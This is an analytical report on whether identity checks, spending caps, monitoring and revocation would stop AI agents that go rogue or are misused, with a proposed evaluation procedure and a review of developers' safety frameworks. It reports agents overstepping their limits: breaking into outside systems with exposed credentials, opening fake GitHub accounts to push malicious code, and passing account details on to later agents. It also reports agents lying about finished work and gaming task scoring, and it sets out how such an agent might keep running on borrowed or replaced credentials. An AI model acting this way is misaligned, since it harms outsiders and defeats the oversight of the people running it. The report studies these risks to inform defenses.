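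METR found less evidence that agents would want to persist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent may take computing power simply because it helps complete a task. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model through an account, but the account had no credit left. Opus searched online for somebody offering a free model and used that instead.

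An agent that breaks the rules to finish an authorised task may need extra computing power for only an afternoon. No bank or cloud provider would have a chance to check its identity in that time, and it would have no reason to seek a longer-lasting account.

A larger or longer rogue deployment would have been much harder in early 2026. METR judged that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude within a few days, or at most weeks. Any single action might go unnoticed, but the model would need many to achieve much, and each would add to the logs and billing records an investigator could compare.

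METR acknowledges limits in its pilot. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also leave without METR telling anyone, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had left after seeing bad results. METR also says that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected some of its decisions.

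The age of the findings is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on them now. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research had grown quickly and become harder to measure. Skill at AI research isn't the same as skill at hiding from an investigation, but the spring result is still better evidence that small rogue deployments were already plausible than that large ones remain out of reach.

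### The July 2026 tests and accounts that need no legal identity

The agents that AISI tested in July 2026 started with much less than an employee's login. They had a cybersecurity challenge to solve and access to the internet. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the count is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

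In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent opened one GitHub account to propose the change and a second, posing as someone else, to endorse it. The agent also researched the project's maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. The Record notes that the agent's main strategy was social rather than technical. One maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

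The agent needed only accounts that it could open itself without a legal identity check, not a bank account, a passport or a borrowed password. If the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who installed the project's next version could have received it. The earlier argument about computing power doesn't apply here, because an agent that attacks through other people's software can do a lot of damage without buying servers.

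A know-your-customer check at GitHub would probably have made the plan harder, because the agent needed at least two seemingly independent people and had no legal identity for even one. But many programmers contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms, and GitHub would lose some of them if it asked everyone for a passport. Careful code review protects a project from both rogue agents and malicious humans with valid passports.

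*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They also created an account whose name looked almost identical to an administrator's. Moody objects to calling such agents rogue because the word makes software sound like a person. The objection is reasonable for these incidents, because the agents were still working on the tasks their developers or testers had set.

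The AISI agents also worked in unusual conditions. Some of their instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. AISI can't be sure how far Mythos 5 believed the people were real. But in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain its behavior.

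An agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, including instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A rogue agent may therefore start with credentials that no person gave it, or take over an account after the agent that opened it has stopped running.

### Personality self-replicators and who pays for the model

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes how an agent might keep running longer by using someone else's access. Its example is OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent. One OpenClaw agent differs from another mainly in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that hold its instructions and personality. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and the agent uses a language model by sending requests to a company that sells access to one.

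Such an agent can copy itself without copying a model. In the essay's example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to the cloud provider DigitalOcean. While Alice sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files across and starts the second agent. Alice asked for this copy, but the same steps would work if she hadn't, and the copy would keep running if she forgot about it.

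RepliBench, the set of self-replication tests discussed earlier, already included the scenario under the name "API only", as the essay acknowledges. The essay ranks this scenario well below a model stealing its own weights, and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but don't threaten civilisation.

An agent of this kind never has to run a model, but somebody has to keep paying for one. Suppose the copy sends 1,000 requests a day at two cents each. That comes to $600 a month, or 15 times the price of the $40 server it runs on. These prices are invented, but an agent that is busy enough to cause trouble will often spend more on thinking than on hosting. The money could come from several places:

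| Who pays for the model | Whose name the seller has | What would probably end the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | The user's | A spending cap, or the user reading the bill |
| A company with a free offer | An invented one, or none | The free allowance running out |
| The victim of a stolen key | The victim's | The victim or the seller noticing |
| A willing supporter | The supporter's | The supporter losing interest, or the seller closing the account |
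| The agent, from its own earnings | An invented one, or none | The money running out, or the seller asking who the customer is |

Whether the user, a theft victim or a supporter pays, the account is still tied to a person's identity. A supporter is plausible, since the essay mentions an entrepreneur who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them. An agent with a supporter has a human-assisted pathway, and the seller's identity check would at least record who the supporter was.

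The agent could keep running without anyone's identity only by using free offers or its own earnings. Free hosting exists, and so does free access to a model, as the Opus 4.6 case shows. But companies usually limit how much they give away, and an agent that spread itself over many free accounts would have to keep opening new ones.

Earning the money was still difficult in spring 2026. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists agents' attempts to support themselves through gig work, prediction markets and new cryptocurrency tokens, and says many failed. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. Newer models may well do better, and $600 a month is a much lower target than the rent for an eight-chip machine.

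The companies that sell model access can also refuse to serve these agents. According to the essay, this is likely to work only partly, because an agent can switch to another company's model. In March, only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long, so agents had few to choose from. Agents have more options as open-weight models improve, because anyone can download these models and many companies can host them. A company also has to recognise an agent before refusing it, which is difficult because a small server that sends requests to a language model looks like thousands of ordinary applications.

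The essay suggests that financial companies consider how to detect agents and when to apply stricter KYC requirements to them. Stricter checks would help against an agent that tried to open a payment account with its earnings. They wouldn't affect the copy on Alice's server while the server was still being charged to her card, because they would only confirm that the card belonged to Alice.

### How long borrowed access can last

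The reply to this objection depends on people limiting, logging and revoking the access they lend their agents. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how well each measure works.

A principal can limit the credentials they lend an agent, but those limits don't stop the agent from finding passwords that other people have left exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve evaluation tasks. OpenAI reports that the agents used exposed credentials to get into outside services, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

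METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived somebody, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld worse ones.

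Logs also don't help until someone reads them. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended. According to Fortune (2026), one of the main findings of OpenAI's report was that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it about the attack without realising that the agents were its own.

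Revocation worked quickly once somebody noticed the misuse. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. AISI stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. GitHub later suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

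So most of the delay was the time it took someone to notice, and a few days can be enough for serious harm. If there is a 10% chance each day that somebody notices a misused credential and cancels it, the credential has a 48% chance of lasting a week but only a 4% chance of lasting 30 days. An agent may have time to steal data before the credential is cancelled, but it almost certainly won't keep access to the same account for a year.

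The reply is weakest against an agent that keeps replacing the credentials it loses. At a 10% daily risk of loss, a credential lasts ten days on average. If the agent gains more than one new credential in the time it takes to lose an old one, its supply will tend to grow, and it could last for years on other people's identities without having one of its own.

This calculation counts each credential as a separate risk, which probably overstates the agent's chances. Someone who discovers one misused credential will usually look for others, as OpenAI did when its investigation found the Hugging Face ones. Each new theft also gives another person a reason to investigate. METR's spring finding that agents couldn't withstand an active investigation suggests that an agent stealing one credential after another inside a single company would have been stopped fairly soon. The finding is less reassuring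 when the credentials belong to a hundred unrelated people, because each of them sees one odd charge and cancels one card.

A rogue agent can survive on someone else's credentials more easily than it can keep growing on them. A household might overlook an extra $40 a month for a server, and a large AI company might overlook one machine among thousands, but almost nobody would overlook the bill for a hundred copies of a leading model. To run that many copies, the agent would need access from very many account holders, or an account that could receive and spend large sums for a long time.

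An agent with access to a user's accounts might try to open a new bank account. The user's files may include a passport scan, and the agent may be able to read the codes a bank sends to the user's phone. These would help it get further through the application than an agent starting from nothing. It would still have to pass any live face check, either by forging the user's face or by persuading the user to help. If the application succeeded, the account would be in the user's name, and the bank could contact the user with questions about the money.

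## Which check matters in which threat model

A deployed agent has to pass the same face check as an agent with no user, but only when it needs a new bank account. The table compares these two cases with three others in which a person wants the harm or helps with it. In every row, the aim is to rent an eight-chip machine for a month, which costs about $11,700 at the price assumed earlier.

A check "binds" if it usually stops the attempt at providers that carry out the check. It "slows" the attempt if most tries get through but need more money, time or help. It "does not bind" if the attempt goes through as easily as an ordinary customer's order. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that the provider has good tools already on the market and that the attempt has passed the checks further left.

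| Threat model | Account opening | Login | Payment authorisation | Monitoring | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser with their own accounts | Does not bind | Does not bind | Does not bind | Slows | Slows |
| Misuser with stolen accounts | Does not bind | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Paid or deceived helper | Slows | Does not bind | Does not bind | Slows | Slows |
| Deployed agent exceeding its instructions | Does not bind | Does not bind | Binds | Slows | Binds |
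| Independent rogue agent with no principal | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind | Slows | Slows |

Each of the three "Binds" entries is in a table row where no person wants the harm or helps with it. Most of these checks require a face, a code or an approval, all of which a willing person can provide.

### Account opening

The "binds" entry for the independent agent is the least certain of the three. In one RepliBench task, a model must generate a selfie and a matching photo of a fabricated ID, good enough to fool a simple KYC system. AISI calls this ability crucial for a rogue agent seeking access to traditional finance. When AISI introduced the tests, the five leading models it tried could rent cloud servers but struggled with KYC checks.

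Those models are now old, and a criminal group has since used automation to pass identity verification at exchanges and marketplaces. But success with a still photograph is weak evidence that an agent could get past a bank that also looks for forged video. An agent that did would then have to keep the account open for a month while moving $11,700, and answer any questions about where the money came from. The rating should fall to "slows" if an agent does all of this without human help.

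In the first row, for a misuser with their own accounts, "does not bind" describes only people who went ahead despite the identity check. Others presumably give up when a bank asks for a passport. The helper's row is rated "slows" because somebody has to find and pay the helper, and a bank's questions may deter a helper who knows only part of the scheme.

### Payment authorisation

European payment law requires "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, meaning two separate proofs, such as a password and a code on a phone. A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) found that this still works against the kinds of fraud that were common when the rules took effect, especially with cards. But fraudsters increasingly manipulate the payer instead. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2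 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of total transaction value.

The table treats a stolen account differently from a deceived helper because a thief who has the victim's password may still lack the victim's phone, whereas a deceived helper has both and uses them willingly. According to the trade news site Payment Expert (2025), authentication can confirm who is starting a payment but not whether somebody is deceiving them. The site also reports that fraud rates for bank transfers can be higher with strong authentication than without it. This is probably because banks apply it more consistently to risky payments, so the higher rates don't show that authentication increases fraud.

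The rating for a stolen account is only "slows" because many cloud providers charge after use, so a thief can run a machine for days before the bank has any payment to approve.

The deployed agent's rating of "binds" depends on the service enforcing a limit. A $50 cap stops an $11,700 order, but an agent using a shared password has no such cap, so the rating falls to "slows". A banking source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) says banks typically flag and block transactions by agents with shared logins.

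### Monitoring

Monitoring could deserve a higher rating than "slows", because researchers have become good at spotting agents. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle (2026) distinguished all six tested agents from humans by combining network and browser signals, even though some agents got past every anti-bot tool in the study. Stealth features often made an agent easier to spot.

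Other detectors do worse. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), three common types of classifier classified 30% to 39% of agents as human. A fourth caught every agent, but it relied on accidental clues such as missing scroll events. These clues come from the software that operates the browser, and they persisted when agents replayed real people's cursor movements. A developer might remove them by changing that software.

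False-alarm rates are also hard to estimate from small samples. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, including about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier had wrongly flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. At the imaginary bank discussed earlier, with 9.9 million human logins a day, that rate would mean about 270,000 false alarms daily.

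Besides, the classifier detects agents regardless of intent. A misuser whose agent gets blocked can log in and order the machine by hand.

### Revocation

Revocation constrains a deployed agent because the person it acts for has every reason to cancel its access. Once the credentials stop working, the agent has to open its own account, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. The rating also fits METR's spring finding that agents inside AI companies could not withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down.

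How long a ban keeps a misuser out depends on the account-opening check. If the provider verifies legal identity and keeps a record of whom it has banned, the misuser needs somebody else's identity to return. So a KYC check that didn't stop a misuser from opening a first account can still make a later ban effective.

The rating for an independent agent is "slows" because we assume the agent has already got past the earlier checks. An agent that has found one careless seller, or successfully forged one identity, can try the same thing again.

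### Whether the agent starts with credentials

The case for identity checks is stronger if the dangerous agent starts without access to anyone's accounts, like a copy of a model on a forgotten computer. If agents usually go rogue while working for somebody, the objection from the previous section is stronger, because the agent can already use that person's verified accounts. Checks at account opening then matter only after the agent loses that access.

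The incidents of July 2026 favour the objection, because the agents were all working on assigned tasks when they overstepped. But most reported agents will have a principal anyway, because companies and testers mostly report on agents they run themselves and a stray copy has nobody to report it.

Better incident records would help settle this. METR plots incidents by how far the agent overreached and how deceptively it acted. Investigators could also record whose credentials the agent used at each step, and what it did when those credentials stopped working. Identity checks would matter less than the table suggests if agents regularly carried on with a second person's credentials, and more if they tended to stop or to fail at the next sign-up page that required a passport.

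### Whether a provider can tell directed from undirected action

The argument that the barrier has moved to account use would be much stronger if a bank could tell whether a customer wanted a payment. The bank would then not have to choose between excluding agents and relying on limits set in advance.

Even a perfect check of whether the customer directed a payment would do little about misuse. A fraudster's agent does what the fraudster told it to do, so a bank that approved every directed payment would approve the fraudster's too. The check would mainly help with deployed agents that exceed their instructions and with stolen accounts, where the real customer directed nothing.

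The available evidence suggests that providers can't yet tell an agent's wanted actions from its unwanted ones. Mills's banking sources said so, though anonymously. Otsuka and colleagues describe how every cryptographic check still passes when someone else takes control of an agent, because its token has a valid signature and its model matches the registered one. Studies of agent detection don't answer the question, because they compare agents with humans rather than wanted actions with unwanted ones.

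A fairly simple experiment could test whether a bank's fraud team can tell when an agent departs from its customer's instructions. Researchers could give the same agent access to many test accounts, have it follow the instructions in half the sessions and depart from them in the other half, and ask the team to sort the sessions. They could then repeat the exercise with a record of the customer's instruction attached to each payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes this kind of record as one of its "Know Your Agent" checks, under the name "provenance". If the fraud team did much better with the records, the case for checking agents at the point of use would no longer depend on what banks can infer from mouse movements.

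Schwab's low count of blocked agents could reflect agents the firm missed. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, attributes the low count to customers not using agents that way in their financial lives, according to Dunya News.

### How much money and time the harm needs

The case for identity checks is weaker when a harm takes less money and time to carry out. An agent that posts malicious code from a free account doesn't need a bank, and an attacker who needs only three hours can finish before most owners notice a stolen token. For such harms, the entry for account opening in the bottom row would move from "binds" towards "does not bind", because the agent could use services that don't verify legal identity.

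At the other end, a harm that needs a lot of computing power for months would strengthen the case considerably. Under the generous assumption that each account holder would overlook an extra $500 a month, an agent would need 24 accounts to pay for one eight-chip machine and 2,340 to pay for a hundred. It would also have to replace any account that somebody closed. A misuser with one well-funded company account avoids these difficulties, so the size of the harm matters much less to the argument about misuse.

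Cryptocurrency is the main uncertainty in between. Evaluators could give an agent $12,000 in cryptocurrency but no legal identity, and supervise it as it tries to rent an eight-chip machine from real sellers for a month. Renting a computer is lawful, so this test wouldn't need a stand-in for the seller. If the agent got the machine and kept it for the month, identity checks would be an obstacle only to much larger purchases or to earning the $12,000. If sellers kept asking for documents or closing the account, the current rating would look about right.

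### Whether the principal notices and revokes

An agent that can use its principal's accounts for months has little need to open its own, so slow revocation supports the objection. If access is revoked quickly, the agent has to go back to opening its own accounts, and the reply that borrowed access doesn't last is stronger.

The result depends heavily on how often people check for misuse. If the daily chance that somebody cancels a misused credential is 1% instead of the 10% assumed earlier, the credential's chance of lasting 30 days rises from 4% to 74%. Neither daily figure comes from data. The daily chance might be above 10% at a large company with a security team and below 1% in a household with a small cloud bill, especially if the agent can also read the household's email and delete the receipts.

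Cloud providers and card issuers could use their own records to measure the time between an agent's first unwanted action and when the customer or provider cut off its access, broken down by the size of the charge. A median of a few days even for small charges would favour the reply. If customers caught the $11,700 bills quickly but left the $40 ones running for a year, the objection would be right about an agent that only tries to survive, and the reply would be right about one that tries to grow.

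Mills reports that some banks are doing "day after" planning so that they can quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access once they notice a problem. This would shorten only the last step, and in July the slow step was noticing the problem.

None of this applies to someone who misuses an agent through their own accounts, because they know what the agent is doing and leave the credentials in place. The provider has to detect the misuse without the customer's help.

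### The claim that survives

The original claim was that identity checks matter mainly against agents acting with no human behind them, and little where a person misuses or helps an agent. A version that fits the evidence better is:

*Proof of legal identity at account opening blocks an AI agent mainly when it has no usable credentials, nobody will supply an identity, and the harm needs more money or time than weakly checked services allow. When a person supplies the identity, the check rarely blocks the agent, but it can raise the cost, leave a name for investigators and make a closed account harder to replace.*

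This is still a reconstruction, and it changes the original in two ways. First, it replaces "no human behind them" with a condition about credentials, because an agent that defies its user may still be able to spend the user's money. Spending limits and revocation are the main defenses against that agent, and proof of identity matters again only once the agent has lost its borrowed access. Second, it separates blocking from the other effects of a check. The original was nearly right that identity checks don't block misusers, but "little" understates the effect of a check that forces a banned fraudster to find another person's passport.

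## How to assess an agent when the identity may be supplied

Suppose a developer asks a new model to open a bank account, and the model fails the bank's identity check every time. The developer then writes in a risk report that the agent failed the identity check, so the risk is low. That conclusion holds for a threat model in which nobody supplies an identity, such as a stray copy of the model on a forgotten computer. It doesn't hold for a fraudster's agent or for an agent that pays a household's bills, since neither of them needs to open an account. (The reasoning is a reconstruction of an easy mistake, not a quotation from any developer.)

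Testers can also make the opposite mistake. If a tester lends an agent a cloud account and the agent keeps a server running for a week, the tester learns a good deal about deployed agents and misuse, but very little about whether a stray copy could have got the server on its own.

In both cases the assessor reports what the agent achieved but not what it had at the start. 80,000 Hours makes a similar complaint about tests of unreleased models. Evaluating the model alone leaves out opportunity, which depends on how well the company has secured its systems. Outside the company, opportunity depends largely on which accounts people lend their agents and how closely they watch the agents.

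### The procedure

An assessor can avoid both mistakes by varying only the agent's access. The procedure below is a proposal based on the threat-model table in the previous section, not an established standard.

1. Name the threat model: who wants the harm, what the agent has to do, and how much money and time that takes.
2. Fix the starting credentials, and write down every account, device, document and sum of money the agent can reach.
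3. Run the task with no identity, with a scoped account, and with full access to a principal's accounts.
4. Test separately whether the agent exceeds its scope while doing ordinary work.
5. Report all the results side by side, including the failures.

In the no-identity runs, the agent has a computer, an internet connection and perhaps some cryptocurrency, but no phone number, documents or existing accounts. In the scoped runs, it might have a cloud key that lets it start small servers and spend up to $50 in total. In the full-access runs, it has the principal's password, saved card, email and text messages. The model, its tools and the time limit have to stay the same across all the runs, or the assessor can't tell whether access made the difference.

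A tester also has to play the principal, in a way that depends on the threat model. A tester playing a misuser completes any face scan the agent asks for and ignores strange charges. One playing an ordinary customer reads the bill once a month and cancels the key if something looks odd. One playing a paid or deceived helper could follow a script that allows one favour, such as registering a phone number, and then stop answering.

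The full-access runs measure what an agent can do when someone tells it to try. They don't show whether an agent with an ordinary job would do the same unasked, which depends heavily on how hard the job is. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. Developers report much lower rates in their own documents, because models cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible.

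An assessor who uses only easy tasks will underestimate how often an agent exceeds its scope. A harder test would be to ask for a website on a $50 budget when the cheapest adequate server costs $60, and to leave a second cloud key, with no spending limit, in a file the agent can read. The agent has no permission to use that key, so the right response is to stop and tell the user. An agent that tries the key has exceeded its scope even if the provider rejects the key, because another provider might have accepted it. Assessors therefore need to count attempts and successes separately.

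### A worked example

Consider an agent that tries to rent a server for a harmful purpose and keep it running for a week. It needs an account, it has to pass the login and payment checks, and it has to avoid revocation for seven days:

*chance of success = chance of having an account × chance of passing login and payment checks × chance of avoiding revocation for a week*

All the numbers in this table are invented.

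| Starting position | Has an account | Passes login and payment checks | Avoids revocation for a week | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Borrowed account | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Cooperating misuser | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Closely watched borrowed account | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

An assessor who reported only the no-identity result would put the agent's chance of success at 1.5%. Lending the agent an account raises that chance 20-fold, to 30%, without making the agent more capable.

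If someone monitors the borrowed account closely enough to cut off 95% of the agents that get past the payment checks, the chance drops to 3%, only twice the figure for an agent with no identity. If real figures were similar, close monitoring would protect against a deployed agent almost as well as never lending it an account, though it would be less effective against a misuser. The principal could also still have the agent pay the bills.

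Each of the three factors is the chance of passing one stage, given that the attempt has passed the earlier stages. The 0.5 in the top row, for example, should be estimated only from accounts that an agent opened without a real identity and then used to pay for a server. A provider may be more suspicious of such an account than of one that a customer opened ten years ago, but the agent's account has no owner to notice a strange charge. Using 0.5 for both kinds of account is a simplification.

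Multiplying the average pass rates for separate checks can give the wrong overall pass rate, even when each average is correct. Suppose half of all attempts are skilful and pass each of two checks 90% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and pass each check 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each check is 50%, so multiplying gives 25%. But 41% of attempts pass both, because most of the attempts that reach the second check are skilful. An assessor who tests each check in isolation and multiplies the results will tend to underestimate the agent's chance of passing them all.

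A longer task also lowers the chance of success, especially with a borrowed account. If the agent has to keep the server for 30 days instead of a week, and the daily chance of revocation stays constant, its chance of success with a borrowed account falls from 30% to about 3%. The cooperating misuser's chance falls only from about 86% to 60%.

These figures also assume that the agent tries. For a deployed agent, the scope test measures how often it does. Suppose the agent tries to rent a server for itself once in 10,000 tasks. Over a million tasks with borrowed accounts, that would mean 100 attempts and about 30 successes. A misuser's agent doesn't have to exceed its instructions, but it may refuse them, so the misuse runs need a refusal rate instead.

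### What a spending cap limits

A spending cap mainly limits how much harm a successful agent can do, and may not affect its chance of success. If the borrowed account has a $50 cap and the server costs $40, the agent still has a 30% chance of success but can't spend more than $50, which would buy about three hours on an eight-chip machine at the price assumed earlier. If the task is to keep such a machine for a month, the same cap blocks the payment and the chance of success falls to roughly zero. The threat model therefore has to include the size of the purchase.

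The cap has to cover total spending, because an agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can still spend $7,000 in a week by making 20 purchases a day. The provider also has to enforce the cap while the machine is running, since by the time the bill arrives the money has already been spent. Even then, an agent that has borrowed a hundred accounts with $50 caps can spend $5,000.

Even a well-enforced spending cap doesn't limit what the agent does with a server it rents for $40, and the losses could be thousands of times the rent. A risk report should give the most the agent could spend and, separately, the worst it could do with what it paid for.

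### How the developers' frameworks treat autonomy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out which AI capabilities require stronger safeguards. None of their thresholds specifies whether an agent must open its own accounts or starts with someone else's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to assuming borrowed access. It has no threshold for acquiring money, computing power or accounts, but its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. An agent could cross that threshold without passing an identity check. But Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely, and expects the threshold to apply mostly inside AI companies in the near term.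 A household agent with a bank login would probably fall outside it.

Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In each report it must specify its threat models and analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards, so it could easily also include the credentials the agent is assumed to start with.

Google DeepMind used to treat autonomy as its own domain, one of four in the first version of its framework, announced in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company defined this domain as the potential misuse of models that can act flexibly over long periods, so it had a person behind the agent in mind.

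Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer has that domain, and none of its capability levels covers acquiring resources. It does have a level for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches if it understands its setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

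Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. When a person supplies the identity, the path no longer includes a KYC check, so the agent needs fewer capabilities. The company considers a model's "affordances", roughly what its setup allows it to do, but doesn't say who provides the accounts. It treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk. Applying that rule would repeat the mistake at the start of this section if a level depended on passing an identity check unaided, but at present none does.

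OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research categories, areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. One example at the highest tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". An identity check could count as a countermeasure, but so could a bank's block on agents that already have a customer's password. OpenAI doesn't say which accounts the model would have at the start, and it describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

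OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later bring out more. Under that rule, a failed KYC test can't show that a model would always fail. But the rule is about hidden or future ability, and an agent with a borrowed account needs no extra ability to succeed.

OpenAI already includes access in its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which *Path to Astra* explains in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access". A threshold for accounts could do the same and also specify the access. It could say, for example, "Given a customer's cloud account with a $500 monthly limit, the model can keep a server that nobody requested running for a week in at least 10% of attempts."

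OpenAI could add something like this soon. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework, partly to reflect the environments in which models operate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, discusses research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. An agent would probably start with different credentials in each setting. It should have almost none in a research sandbox, but it may have an employee's permissions inside the company and a customer's accounts after release.

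All three companies already state what a person starts with when they assess biological weapons risks. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs. OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources. Stating which accounts an agent starts with would be a fairly small addition.

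System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, contain results relevant to the scope test. 80,000 Hours quotes two from 2026. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. The Opus 4.7 card lists fabrication and dishonesty when caught among the model's greatest shortcomings compared with human staff. An agent that lies about its work is harder for a principal to supervise, but these results don't measure what the agent could do with a borrowed bank card.

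A threshold for accounts might also be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) says that one of its thresholds for automated AI research has become increasingly difficult to rule out, and that the assessments are more subjective than it would like. It had already noted this in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Deciding whether an agent "could" keep a server for a week would be similarly subjective, although which credentials it started with is a matter of fact.

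A broader objection to starting from a named threat model comes from the blogger thezvi, who argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it is a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially with autonomous replication. The events of July 2026 lend this some support, since few assessors would have thought to list an agent that leaves its account details in public for later agents to use. The full-access runs partly answer the objection, because the assessor can set a goal and let the agent find its own route. But the list of threat models will always be incomplete, and a risk report should say so.

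### The cost of more test conditions

AISI generally ran each task ten times per model for its trends report. At that rate, 20 tasks would take 200 runs for one access condition and 600 for three, before any scope tests. Ten runs may also be too few. In the worked example, an agent with no identity has a 1.5% chance of success, so it has an 86% chance of failing all ten runs. An assessor would need about 200 runs of that one task to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even an agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten runs about one time in twenty.

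Assessors can save some work by testing the agent with full access first. If an agent that has a password, a card and a phone can't set up a server, it almost certainly can't do so without them, and the assessor can skip most of the runs without an identity. The assessor shouldn't skip them if the agent failed only because the account's owner noticed the charge, since an agent using an invented identity has no such owner.

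OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also says that stricter security for its research systems has been very expensive and has delayed frontier research. In August, a significant number of its workloads were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new requirements.

### Legal limits on using real accounts

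Opening a real bank account under an invented name would be fraud in many countries, even as part of a test. Lending an agent a real account is easier to do lawfully, at least with a cloud provider. A member of the test team can sign up in their own name, tell the provider about the test and pay with a prepaid card. But many banks forbid customers from sharing passwords, so the assessor would probably need a bank's agreement.

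Testing whether people will lend an agent their identities also raises an ethical problem. A freelancer who knows that the client is an AI agent in a safety test may behave differently from one who doesn't, but an assessor shouldn't trick strangers into lending their identities. One compromise would be to recruit people who agree in advance to a study that may involve deception, and to end the test before they hand over any real documents.

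Realistic tests can also harm outsiders, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target that company. OpenAI has since added controls to keep its higher-risk work off the internet. These controls make the tests safer but less realistic. An agent without internet access can't deal with a real bank or cloud provider, so the assessor has to build an imitation.

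### What a mock identity check can't show

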